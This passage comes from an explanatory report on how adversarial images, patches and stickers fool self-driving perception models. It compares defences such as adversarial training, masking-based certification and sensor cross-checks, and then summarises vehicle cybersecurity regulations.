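The main measure is mAP50, which combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real signs that the detector finds. Accepting less confident detections usually raises recall but also adds false detections. Average precision (AP) is the detector's precision averaged across all levels of recall. The "50" refers to the usual rule that a detection's box must overlap the true one by at least 50 percent. The "m" stands for the mean over all object classes, though this test had only one.

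| Trained on | Noise | One-step | Auto-PGD | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 70.49 | 72.65 | 95.09 | 88.97 |
| Noise | – | 89.27 | 95.62 | 83.98 |
| One-step | 94.46 | – | 95.13 | 87.83 |
| Auto-PGD | 98.85 | 85.60 | – | 85.61 |
| Stickers | 55.13 | 40.78 | 88.13 | – |
| Mixed | 90.57 | 88.63 | 87.90 | 81.95 |

Training the detector on stickers lowered its score against the one-step attack to 40.78 percent, from 72.65 percent for the undefended detector. It still found about 60 percent of the signs, almost the same as before. But a third of its detections were wrong, up from a tenth, so a car using it might brake for stop signs that do not exist.

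Chen and colleagues conclude that the detector had overfitted to the sticker pattern. Models trained on the one-step attack or Auto-PGD gave more even results.

Mixed training seems to have lowered the scores against Auto-PGD and stickers, but the Auto-PGD score may be wrong. The mixed model had a precision of 99.09 percent and a recall of 97.64 percent in that test. The usual way of calculating average precision would give a score of at least 96 from those two numbers, not 87.90. The sticker-trained model's score of 40.78 does not conflict with its precision and recall in this way.

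Auto-PGD was also surprisingly weak. The undefended detector scored 95.09 under Auto-PGD but only 70.49 under random noise. An attack that uses the model's gradients should do more damage than random changes of the same size, so Auto-PGD was probably poorly set up for this task. High scores against it are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

### Cleaning the image instead

Chen and colleagues also tested defences that process each image before the model analyses it. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Bit-depth reduction reduces the number of brightness levels, which can erase faint changes. Randomisation resizes the image or adds a border or noise, so that an attacker's pattern no longer lines up as planned.

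DiffPIR is a more elaborate method that uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned what ordinary pictures look like. It alternates between removing noise and adjusting the result to be closer to the camera's image, so that the scene stays the same.

They also tried contrastive learning, which retrains the detector to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same picture. They tested it only on stop signs.

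| Defence | Distance error within 20 m, Auto-PGD (m) | Distance error at 60–80 m, Auto-PGD (m) | Stop-sign mAP50, one-step attack | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.49 | 72.65 | None |
| Median blurring | 25.57 | 2.20 | 85.49 | About 20 ms |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.87 | 0.94 | 74.04 | About 20 ms |
| Randomisation | 5.04 | −21.25 | 75.58 | About 20 ms |
| Diffusion | 4.98 | −3.77 | 97.81 | 1 to 2 seconds |
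| Contrastive learning | – | – | 76 to 80 | None |
| Mixed adversarial training | 5.84 | 1.47 | 88.63 | None |

Diffusion did best on stop signs and slightly outperformed adversarial training at close range, but it is far too slow, because a car travelling at 60 km/h covers 17 to 33 metres in the time diffusion takes to clean one image. Randomisation is fast enough, but it made distant cars seem more than 20 metres closer than they were, probably because resizing and noise destroy the little detail the image contains at that range.

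Cleaning can also do harm when the attack is weak. Diffusion increased the size of the mean error from 0.30 to 1.06 metres with random noise on a car within 20 metres. An attacker who knows which cleaning method a car uses can look for a pattern that survives it.

### Why the attacks have to be recomputed

Chen and colleagues appear to have tested every defence on fixed sets of attacked images. They describe attacking the original models and testing the retrained models on the resulting images, but they don't describe any new attacks on the retrained models. An adaptive attack, computed against the defended model itself, could do much more damage.

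The earlier linear example shows why. A change that shifted one model's score by 5 shifted a second model's by only 2.5, because a quarter of the second model's weights had the opposite sign. If the second model were a retrained version of the first, a test with the old images would suggest that the training had halved the attack's effect. But an attacker who uses the new weights can shift the score by 5 again, so the new model is just as easy to fool.

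Something similar may have happened with OpenPilot's model, where training on random noise alone cut the Auto-PGD error from 34.45 to 7.43 metres, nearly as much as mixed training did. The noise may have made the model more robust, or the old attack may no longer have matched the retrained weights. Finding out which would require a new attack on the retrained model.

A proper adaptive test goes roughly like this:

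1. Finish training the defended model and keep its weights fixed.
2. Compute the gradient through the whole defence, including any step that cleans the image. If that step is random, average over many random versions of it.
3. Attack with many small steps from several random starting points.
4. Aim for the most dangerous result, such as an overestimated distance, and not just any error.
5. Raise the perturbation budget until the model fails. Every model should fail if the attacker can replace the whole image, so if this one does not, something is wrong with the attack.

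Fixed attacks are still worth testing, since a vandal might print a pattern that someone published years ago. But these tests cannot show how well the model would perform against an attacker who has a copy of it.

### Patches on signs, people and vehicles

Training a detector against patches on one kind of object may do little to protect another. Wu and colleagues trained a small YOLO detector on stop signs with patches, then tested it on patches designed to attack the undefended detector. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the object, gave it the wrong label or placed its bounding box badly.

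| Object | Patches tested | Success against undefended detector (percent) | Success after stop-sign training (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 4 | 38 to 85 | 9 to 19 |
| Traffic light | 2 | 44 to 73 | 23 to 48 |
| Car | 2 | 87 to 91 | 50 to 61 |
| Person | 2 | 59 to 69 | 65 to 68 |

The training gave traffic lights and cars some protection but did not protect people, and one of the two patches on people worked better after it. On ordinary images, the detector's mAP50 fell from 56.2 to 53.9, a modest loss if stop signs are the main concern.

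Wu and colleagues also put a printed patch on a real stop sign on a private road and drove towards it. The patch had no effect on the undefended detector from 20 to 12 metres away, but it worked in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. The detector trained on stop-sign patches did about as well as their own defence, which let the attack succeed in 2.5 to 5.8 percent of frames, depending on the version. A detector trained on patches on people did much worse. They recomputed attacks against their own defence but not against the adversarially trained detectors, so the comparison may favour those detectors.

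Recent driving systems often combine images from several cameras into a map of the surroundings seen from above, called a bird's-eye view. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a pattern that covers a whole car and makes models that use this view miss the car or misjudge its position. They then retrained eight models on 500 simulated scenes containing the camouflaged car.

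*SABER* (2025) tested an adversarially trained model, BEVDet, against a different kind of attack from the one used in its training. The attack places patterned objects beside vehicles and leaves the vehicles unchanged. BEVDet had trained on a dataset in which 10 percent of the images contained faint pixel changes, made with a 20-step attack and a budget of 8/255.

The table shows detection scores from 0 to 100. They are not comparable between the two studies.

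| Model | Attack | Unaltered, before training | Unaltered, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | Camouflage | 61.8 | Not reported | 19.1 | 61.5 |
| BEVFormer-small | Camouflage | 72.1 | Not reported | 28.5 | 47.9 |
| BEVFormer-tiny | Camouflage | 51.4 | Not reported | 38.1 | 41.6 |
| BEVDet | Patterned objects | 30.9 | 28.4 | 13.0 | 14.7 |

BEVFormer-base recovered almost completely, but Lyu and colleagues used the same camouflage pattern in training and testing, with different camera positions. The model could therefore have learned to recognise that one pattern as a car without becoming any harder to fool with a new one.

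The extra training probably also made at least one model better at handling scenes from that simulator. Lift-Splat-Shoot, which marks the areas that vehicles occupy, scored 50.9 on the ordinary car before this training and 61.4 on the camouflaged car afterwards. Resistance to the attack alone cannot explain why the model beat its original score on the ordinary car.

After adversarial training, BEVDet scored only 1.7 points higher under attack and 2.5 points lower on unaltered scenes. This comparison slightly understates the benefit, because even plain grey objects make nearby vehicles harder to detect. Adding the adversarial pattern to the objects lowered the original model's score by another 13.3 points and the retrained model's by 9.0, so the training removed about a third of the pattern's effect. The test was an easy one, however, because the pattern had been designed for the original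 model.

### Lidar and combined sensors

Recent studies of lidar and combined sensors offer more evidence about attacks than about adversarial training. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that newer lidar detectors clearly beat older ones on clean data but struggled to detect subtle inconsistencies in an object's shape. It recommends adding adversarial data to the detectors' training.

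*ATLAS* (2026) provides a large set of real driving sequences with false lidar points added or real ones removed, for testing detectors against spoofing. It covers detectors that use a single lidar scan, several scans in a row, or lidar and cameras together. Its main warning is that a detector's accuracy on clean data does not predict how well it resists spoofing.

Adding radar does not guarantee protection against attacks on the camera. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), even the weakest camera attack tested, a vertical motion blur, cut the performance of object detectors that combine cameras and radar by about 20 percent. The attack did not alter the radar data, but the change in the camera's features was large enough to dominate the combined result.

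Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025) reached a similar conclusion about cameras and lidar in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, a report funded by the US Department of Transportation. They found that combining the two sensors gave limited protection in simulation. In one run, the model failed to detect another car and a collision followed.

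### From better perception to better driving

Researchers can use end-to-end models to measure directly how adversarial training affects the planned path. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) retrained two of these models, UniAD and VAD, in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*. Both models link modules for tasks such as tracking vehicles, predicting their movements and planning a path.

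The method adds adversarial changes to the camera images and to the data that passes between modules. It searches for changes that maximise the total loss of all the modules. During training, it adjusts the weight of each module's loss every 100 batches so that no single task dominates.

The table gives the average distance between the planned path and the correct one over the next three seconds. This is a much better test than one with old images because the attacker could use the retrained model's own gradients.

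| Model | Training | Error on unaltered images (m) | Error under AutoAttack (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Ordinary | 1.08 | 2.55 |
| UniAD | Standard multi-step adversarial | 1.46 | 2.31 |
| UniAD | Module by module | 1.28 | 1.78 |
| VAD | Ordinary | 0.73 | 1.35 |
| VAD | Standard multi-step adversarial | 1.26 | 1.42 |
| VAD | Module by module | 1.08 | 1.24 |

For UniAD, the new method looks worthwhile, since it cut the error under attack by 0.77 metres and added 0.20 metres on unaltered images. For VAD, it cut the error under attack by only 0.11 metres and added 0.35 metres on unaltered images, so an operator that expects attacks to be rare would have little reason to retrain VAD with it. Standard adversarial training made VAD worse both under attack and on unaltered images.

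Zhang and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks that interfere with the connections between modules. The strongest attack targeted the planned path. The training cut UniAD's error under this attack by 58 percent, from about 6 metres to 2.5. This is a severe test in one respect, because a roadside attacker could not alter those connections. But each attack took only five steps, and a longer search might have found a more damaging one.

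### Simulated drives

Small errors in a path may not matter, or they may build up into a crash. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran both models in CARLA, a driving simulator where each decision changes what the cameras record next. They added the same noise pattern to every camera image.

CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. *AD²* lists the penalties in an earlier version of the scoring: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 80 percent of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light would score 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6.

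| Model and measure | No attack, original model | Attack, original model | Attack, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, driving score | 39.4 | 37.9 | 38.9 |
| UniAD, successful emergency braking (percent) | 14.5 | 7.3 | 27.4 |
| VAD, driving score | 37.7 | 25.6 | 35.4 |
| VAD, successful emergency braking (percent) | 14.5 | 0 | 11.8 |

VAD seems to have recovered about four-fifths of its lost driving score, based on the final score of 35.39 in the paper's table. However, the paper's text gives that score as 26.87, which would mean VAD recovered only about a tenth of the loss. UniAD's braking result is also odd, because the retrained model did almost twice as well under attack as the original did without an attack.

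Both models drove poorly to begin with, failing at emergency braking about 85 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues give no driving scores for the retrained models without an attack, so we don't know whether retraining made everyday driving worse.

Wu and colleagues measured how often a simulated car ran a stop sign that had a patch on it. At 40 km/h, the undefended car did so in more than half of its runs, even after they adjusted the patch's brightness to blend in better with the surroundings. They repeated the test with their own defence, but not with an adversarially trained detector.

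*RiskStage* (2026) measured collisions after three end-to-end models were trained on dangerous traffic situations instead of altered images. In tests where the model's decisions did not affect what happened next, all three had the fewest collisions on dangerous scenes when their extra training used only such scenes. But in full simulated drives, they did best when only 25 or 50 percent of the extra training scenes were dangerous. With altered images too, the training mix that does best in simpler tests may not do best in full drives, and developers could miss this if they test only single frames or short planned paths.

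### Cost and use in production cars

Adversarial training takes a lot of computing time for a large driving model. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to UniAD, one pass through the training data took a full day on a machine with eight NVIDIA A800 processors. Three passes cut the error under a multi-step attack from 2.43 to 1.72 metres, and two more reduced it only to 1.68. The researchers started from a finished model to save time, since UniAD's original training took 20 passes. A company that regularly updates its perception model would have to repeat at least part of this training, and rerun the test attacks, for each new version.

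Lopez Pellicer and colleagues score defences for autonomous systems on four criteria: speed, computing cost, whether the defence can adapt to new threats, and whether people can understand how it works. Adversarial training does well on speed inside the car, but the results for stickers, people and patterned objects suggest that it adapts poorly.

There is little evidence from production systems. OpenPilot's model runs in cars that people drive, but Chen and colleagues tested it on recorded video, so its mistakes could not affect a car's movements. Zhang and colleagues list tests on real vehicles as future work.

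These studies also do not show that carmakers use adversarial training, because the researchers retrained the models themselves. Outside tests cannot settle the question either. The commercial cars that resisted most sticker attacks in 2024 may have had adversarially trained models, but their memory of previously detected signs or different training data could also have protected them. Even if a developer discloses that it uses adversarial training, outsiders would still need to know which attacks it trained against, how strong those attacks were, how much accuracy the model lost on unaltered images, and whether anyone has tested the finished model with new attacks designed against it.

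## What protects against attacks that training did not cover?

Several other defences can help, but all have limits. Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a model's output. Attack detectors flag suspicious images, and cross-checks compare the camera's results with the car's other sensors, its map and earlier frames. When a check fails, the car can slow down or stop, but that may be the attacker's goal.

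### Proving robustness with random noise

After adversarial training, developers can usually say only that the attacks they tried did not work. Randomised smoothing lets them prove that no attack below a certain size can work. The defended classifier makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs them all through an ordinary network and returns the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that an attacker cannot change this label with any alteration smaller than the radius R:

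R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
- p₁ is the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p₂ is the probability of the runner-up.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

To get the size of an alteration, square the change to each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root.

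Suppose σ is 0.5, and the network labels 90 percent of the noisy copies "stop sign" and 10 percent "speed limit". Then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

An alteration shifts all the noisy copies in the same direction, which in the worst case is straight towards the images that the network labels "speed limit". A shift of 0.3 would then lower the share of "stop sign" labels from 90 to 75 percent, and a shift of 0.64 would lower it to 50 percent. The proof does not depend on how the network works, so it holds for networks of any size.

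Smoothing's proof covers even stronger attacks that nobody has found yet, but only if they make very small changes to the image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, a size of 0.64 lets them alter each value by about 0.4/255. The 8/255 budget often used in adversarial training is 19 times larger. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels that changes every value by half the brightness range has a size of about 28, so the proof does not cover roadside stickers.

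The noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues used a classifier that got 67 percent of unaltered images right and could certify 49 percent of images at a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3, those figures fell to 44 and 12 percent.

Another drawback is time, because the classifier has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, and a car would have to do this for every sign. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the developer can be 99.9 percent sure that p₁ is at least 0.933. With σ at 0.5, that gives a radius of 0.75, and 1,000 copies with the same label give a radius of 1.23.

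### Covering every place a patch could be

Patches need a different kind of proof. *IPG* (2025) points out that a patch can appear in so many places that making a new one at every step of a detector's training is impractical. Masking methods handle all of these places with a limited number of masks.

The best-known method for classifiers is *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021). It blanks out one square of the image at a time, and the squares overlap enough for at least one to hide the whole patch. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to pictures of signs 128 pixels wide. For a patch 20 pixels wide, the masks were 38 pixels wide and placed 19 pixels apart. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 37. A patch that starts at pixel 18 ends at pixel 37, so the first mask hides it, and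 a patch that starts at pixel 19 falls under the second. The same spacing works vertically, so a 6 × 6 grid of masks covers every position.

PatchCleanser then chooses a label:

1. Run the classifier on the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each masked image whose label differs from the majority, and add a second mask in every position. If the label never changes, return it.
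3. If no label passes step 2, return the majority label.

Suppose the classifier labels an unaltered stop sign correctly under every mask and every pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch. One mask hides the patch completely, leaving the same image as the unaltered sign under that mask, so the classifier gives the right label. The wrong label therefore cannot be unanimous in step 1. It cannot pass step 2 either, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. The right label passes step 2 because, once the first mask has hidden the patch, the classifier still gives that label under any second mask.

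The result is correct whatever the attacker prints on the patch, even if they know the weights and the defence. To certify a test image, the developer checks all 666 mask combinations (36 single masks and 630 pairs).

| Test | Patch, share of image (percent) | Correct on unaltered images (percent) | Certified (percent) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 36 masks | 2 | 84 | 62 | 672 ms |
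| ImageNet, fewer masks | 2 | 83 | 44 | 79 ms |
| Traffic signs, ordinary training | 2.4 | 96 | 5 | – |
| Traffic signs, mask-aware training | 2.4 | 94 | 60 | – |

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 9 metres in 672 milliseconds and about 1 metre in 79 milliseconds. Several processors could share the work, or the car could run the defence on only some frames.

The defence did badly on traffic signs at first because a mask can hide the part that distinguishes one sign from another. A limit of 30 looks the same as a limit of 80 when the digits are hidden, and Saxena and colleagues could not certify any of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test with a small, ordinarily trained network. To address this, they trained the classifier on signs covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra masks near the centre.

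This raised the certified share from 5 to 60 percent, but the defended classifier misread about 6 percent of unaltered signs, compared with less than 1 percent for an ordinarily trained classifier without any defence. On signs with actual patches, which were made to attack the undefended classifier and added digitally, the new version read 86 percent correctly. The ordinarily trained classifier read 77 percent correctly without PatchCleanser and 75 percent with it.

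### What the patch proof assumes

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) still calls PatchCleanser the state of the art for classifiers that give each image one label. But the developer has to guess how many patches an attacker will use and how large the largest will be. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes this as a general limit of certified patch defences. On ImageNet, the certified share is 63 percent for a single patch covering 2 percent of the image. It falls to 46 percent for a single patch covering 8 percent, and also for two patches covering 1 percent each. The stop-sign attack of 2017 used several separate stickers, so a defence built for a single small patch would give no guarantee against it.

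The certificate also applies only to unaltered test images whose correct labels the developer knows. On the road, a sign may already have a patch on it when the car's camera captures it. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the earlier masking test can never certify such an image if the patch fools the classifier. Even when PatchCleanser returns the right label for that image, the car has no certificate showing that the label is reliable.

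Their own method can certify some of these images by hiding up to four areas at once. On ImageNet, it certified 35 percent of images with a patch 16 pixels wide. The extra masks take a lot of computation, since 36 masks give more than 66,000 combinations of up to four.

### Finding objects despite a patch

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov et al., 2022) adapts masking to defend against attacks that hide objects from a detector. It draws 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, blanking out one side and then the other, which makes 120 masked images. A patch of any shape or size lies entirely on one side of some of these lines, so the developer can run the defence without guessing the patch's dimensions.

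The same object will appear in many of the masked images, so ObjectSeeker drops a box from a masked image if more than 60 percent of it lies inside a box from the full image. It keeps and merges the remaining boxes, because they may mark objects that a patch has hidden.

To certify an object, the developer checks every possible patch position. For each position, the detector must still find enough of the object in at least one masked image that excludes the patch. The table shows the share of objects certified against a patch covering 1 percent of the image, for two detectors tested on everyday photographs.

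| Patch position | YOLOR (percent) | Swin (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 59 | 68 |
| Close to it | 47 | 55 |
| On it | 18 | 23 |

An object counts as found if a box with the right label touches any part of it. This is a weak standard, but such a detection is enough to justify braking.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee is strongest when the patch is far from the pedestrian, as a patch on a bus-shelter advertisement could be. The guarantee is weak for a pattern on the pedestrian's own clothes, because blanking out the pattern also blanks out much of the person. ObjectSeeker also gives no guarantee against patches that create false objects.

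On unaltered photographs, ObjectSeeker lowered YOLOR's average precision only from 94.3 to 92.9. The bigger problem is that it runs the detector 120 times on each image. With eight graphics processors and other optimisations, Xiang and colleagues reduced the processing time to 40 milliseconds per image, or 25 images a second. A self-driving car has several cameras and would need to process the images from each of them this way.

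### Flagging a doctored sign

An attack detector checks images for tampering and leaves the original classifier unchanged. One type uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Developers train it only on images of unaltered road signs, so it learns to rebuild those well. A doctored sign contains patterns it has not learned to rebuild, so the difference between the input and the output is larger. If that difference exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm.

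Such a detector needs no examples of attacks, so in principle it could catch attacks that adversarial training did not cover. Martinović, Mateo Sanguino and colleagues (2025), in *One Possible Path Towards a More Robust Task of Traffic Sign Classification*, tested one on German traffic signs. With a large perturbation budget of 0.1 (about 25/255), it caught 93.9 percent of the attacked images, and 94.9 percent of its alarms were correct. It did not work well with small budgets, because a faintly altered sign is almost as easy to rebuild as the original.

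They therefore built a second version that rebuilds the classifier's internal features instead of the image. Small changes to pixels grow as they pass through the network. Attacks with a budget of 0.02 changed the features of the last convolutional layer by an average of 81 percent. This version detected between 72 and 100 percent of attacks, depending on the budget, but also raised an alarm for about 70 percent of unaltered signs.

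The study does not give a false-alarm rate for the first version. If the test contained equal numbers of attacked and unaltered signs, the rate was about 5 percent.

| Version | Attacks caught at a budget of 0.1 (percent) | False alarms per 10,000 unaltered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilds the image | 94 | About 500 |
| Rebuilds the features | 100 | About 7,000 |

If one sign in 10,000 were doctored, fewer than one in 500 of the first version's alarms would be real. Martinović and colleagues consider even the 70 percent rate acceptable, because a false alarm leads only to a cautious response, such as asking a person for help.

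That seems far too optimistic for a robotaxi fleet. Waymo has reported about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars. If each car read 1,000 signs a day and sent every alarm to an agent, the agents would have about 40 seconds per alarm at a 5 percent alarm rate and about 3 seconds at a 70 percent rate.

Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but less than one might hope. A dirty or faded sign is hard to reconstruct in every frame, so its false alarms tend to occur in consecutive frames.

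The study's attacks also targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the autoencoder could search for a change that fools the classifier and that the autoencoder can easily rebuild. The study did not test patches, which are the more realistic threat on the road.

### Comparing the car's own sources

A printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from the camera does not change how far away the pedestrian is, so lidar may still detect them even if the camera's model never trained on that pattern. Lidar also seems harder to fool than a camera, though attacks on it are becoming more common and more sophisticated, according to *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024).

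How much protection this gives depends on what the car does when the sensors disagree. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of fooling each of the camera, lidar and radar, independently of the others:

| Rule for reporting an obstacle | Real obstacle stays hidden (percent) | False obstacle appears (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor is enough | 0.1 | 27 |
| Two of the three must agree | 2.8 | 2.8 |
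| All three must agree | 27 | 0.1 |

A rule that makes it harder to hide a pedestrian makes it easier to create a phantom one.

In practice, the sensors do not fail independently, because an object's shape affects both how it looks to the camera and where it reflects laser pulses. An odd shape could therefore cause the camera's model to make an error while also scattering the pulses away from the car.

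Combining the sensors inside one network can also spread an error, and Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that sensor fusion may amplify an attack. This is consistent with the earlier camera-radar and camera-lidar tests, in which a second sensor gave only limited protection. It is probably safer to give each sensor its own detector and have a separate program compare the results.

Cameras and lidar also disagree during ordinary driving. Lidar receives no reflection from a surface that absorbs the pulse or lets it through, and heavy rain, fog or snow can disrupt it. If the camera detects an object and lidar does not, weather is a far more likely cause than an attack.

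Not every car has these sensors. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving rely on cameras and deliberately leave out lidar and radar, so an attack that works on one camera may also work on another.

Lidar cannot check what the camera reads on a traffic sign, so even a car with lidar has little to compare that reading against. A stored map can help with permanent signs, but it may be out of date, and it cannot help with temporary signs at roadworks. Martinović and colleagues expect future signs to carry radio tags, which could provide a check on the camera. A digitally signed message from a roadside unit could do the same, but few junctions have such a unit.

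A car can compare successive frames without extra equipment. Some commercial cars already store the signs they detect, which makes some sign-hiding attacks far less effective. The same idea applies to pedestrians, because a person cannot vanish from the middle of a lane in a tenth of a second. But the check fails if the adversarial pattern hides the pedestrian from the moment they come into view, because the car has no earlier detection to compare against.

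### Slowing down when sources disagree

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h when its lidar detects an object 40 metres ahead and its camera detects an empty lane. Gentle braking, at 3 metres per second squared, would stop the car in about 32 metres. If the car keeps its speed, it has about half a second to decide before it must brake or risk needing an emergency stop.

If the vehicle gently slows to 30 km/h first, it will still be 19 metres from the object and will need only 12 metres to stop. That gives it nearly three seconds in total to collect more frames from closer range. If the object turns out not to exist, the passengers have lost a few seconds.

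Emergency braking should require stronger evidence, unless it is the only way left to avoid a collision. Kim and Kaur point out that a sudden stop for a false object could injure passengers. If the disagreement persists, the car can ask a remote assistant for advice or pull over, which is usually safer than stopping in the lane.

This kind of fallback protects against unforeseen attacks as long as they make the sources disagree. If an attack fools every source at once, the fallback does not trigger and the car keeps driving.

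### Stopping traffic on purpose

Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, detects patches but does not recover the correct label. It certified 74 percent of ImageNet images, more than PatchCleanser, because raising an alarm is easier than finding the right answer. Xiang and colleagues criticise it because an attacker can set off the alarm every time. This is a serious problem in a car with no human driver to take over, since an attacker could cause a traffic jam without making the car misread anything. PatchCleanser and ObjectSeeker avoid this problem by always giving an answer.

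A pattern that stops one car may stop the whole fleet. Suppose a robotaxi reaches a doctored sign on a narrow street every minute, and a remote agent needs two minutes to clear each car. The queue then grows by one car every two minutes and blocks the ordinary traffic behind it. Jamming the cellular signal there would also cut the cars off from the remote agents.

The operator can limit the damage by having an agent check the first car's images and send the rest of the fleet a signed map update with the sign's correct meaning, so that those cars no longer have to stop for it. This works for a sticker that stays in place, but less well for projected light, which the attacker can switch off before anyone looks and switch on again in the next street.

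## What do regulations and standards require?

Rules in Europe, China and many other countries require carmakers to protect a vehicle's communication links and software updates. None of the main vehicle rules includes a test for inputs designed to fool a perception model. The United States has no federal cybersecurity standard for cars, although its regulator can order recalls.

### UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity

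In countries that use type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of that approval. It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new models in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne.

The current text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), covers cars, buses, lorries, motorcycles and trailers that have at least one electronic control unit. The manufacturer must first show that it can manage cyber risks from development until the last vehicle of a model leaves the road. The certificate for this lasts up to three years. For each model, the manufacturer must then assess the risks, protect against them and test the protection. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle. After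 that, the manufacturer must watch for attacks and report at least once a year on whether its protections still work.

An annex lists threats and the protection each one calls for. These entries concern links and updates:

| Threat | Required protection |
|---|---|
| Forged V2X or satellite-navigation messages | The vehicle verifies the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives |
| One sender posing as many vehicles | Secure storage of cryptographic keys |
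| Eavesdropping | Protection of confidential data sent to or from the vehicle |
| Floods of useless data, or blocked messages | Measures to detect the attack and recover |
| Tampered over-the-air updates | Secure update procedures |
| Theft of the software provider's keys | Secure storage of cryptographic keys |

If a listed protection is not enough, as with unauthenticated GPS signals, the manufacturer must find another.

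The regulation requires manufacturers to use cryptography that follows "consensus standards" or to justify the exception, but it does not name any algorithms. Its list of threats does include algorithms that are "already or soon to be deprecated", so after the NSA's warning in December 2026, an authority could reasonably ask a carmaker how it plans to replace P-256.

Authorities also decide for themselves how strict to be. Each one has to tell the others what minimum performance it expects for each requirement. For example, the Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) published its own procedures and criteria. Germany has reported a case in which one authority certified a manufacturer's management system and another approved the vehicle, which made the rules harder to enforce. Five countries have proposed requiring the same authority to do both, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks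 vehicle rules.

### Does Regulation 155 cover an altered stop sign?

Regulation 155 does not mention altered signs or adversarial examples. The closest entries in its list of threats are interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. Its example of the second is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The matching protections control access, which would not help against a sticker on a sign.

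The regulation arguably covers such attacks anyway, because manufacturers must consider "any other relevant risk" as well as the listed ones. But it defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and someone who puts a sticker on a sign does not touch the car. An authority that took the broader view could ask a manufacturer to address the risk, but the regulation specifies no method or minimum result.

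However, one entry on falsified driving data suggests comparing information from different sources, which is also one of the better defences against altered signs.

### UN Regulation 156 on updates

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* came into force in January 2021 and covers vehicles that can receive software updates, including farm tractors. The manufacturer must show that it protects the authenticity and integrity of updates and tracks which software each vehicle has.

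Manufacturers give approved software an identification number so that it can be tracked. UL's *Software update management systems according to UNECE R156* gives the example of steering software, whose number begins with RX79 because UN Regulation 79 covers steering. The guide adds that manufacturers must be able to restore the previous state if an update fails.

These rules also affect adversarial training. An operator that retrains its perception model against a new adversarial patch has to send out new weights, and the manufacturer must first check whether the change affects anything an authority has approved. UN guidance from 2023, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommended that AI updates not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. These checks could delay the response to a new attack, but they could also catch retraining that makes a detector worse, as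 sticker training did.

### China's GB 44495

China's mandatory standard, SAC's *GB 44495-2024 Technical requirements for vehicle cybersecurity* (2024), took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles, and to trailers with an electronic control unit. Like Regulation 155, it requires a cybersecurity management system, but it also sets technical requirements and describes how to test them.

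The technical requirements cover external connections, communications, software updates and data. A car must verify the identity of the manufacturer's cloud platform, and check that certificates are valid when it exchanges V2X messages with other vehicles or roadside units. It must also check that over-the-air updates are authentic and unaltered before installing them. An inspector can test such rules directly, for instance by sending the car a message with an expired certificate. None of the requirements covers errors in a perception model.

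A companion standard, *GB 44496-2024* (2024), covers software updates in more detail. In November 2026, China also approved voluntary standards for roadside computing devices and for managing the certificates in cars' V2X units. They take effect in February 2027, according to Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

### The new UN rules for driverless vehicles

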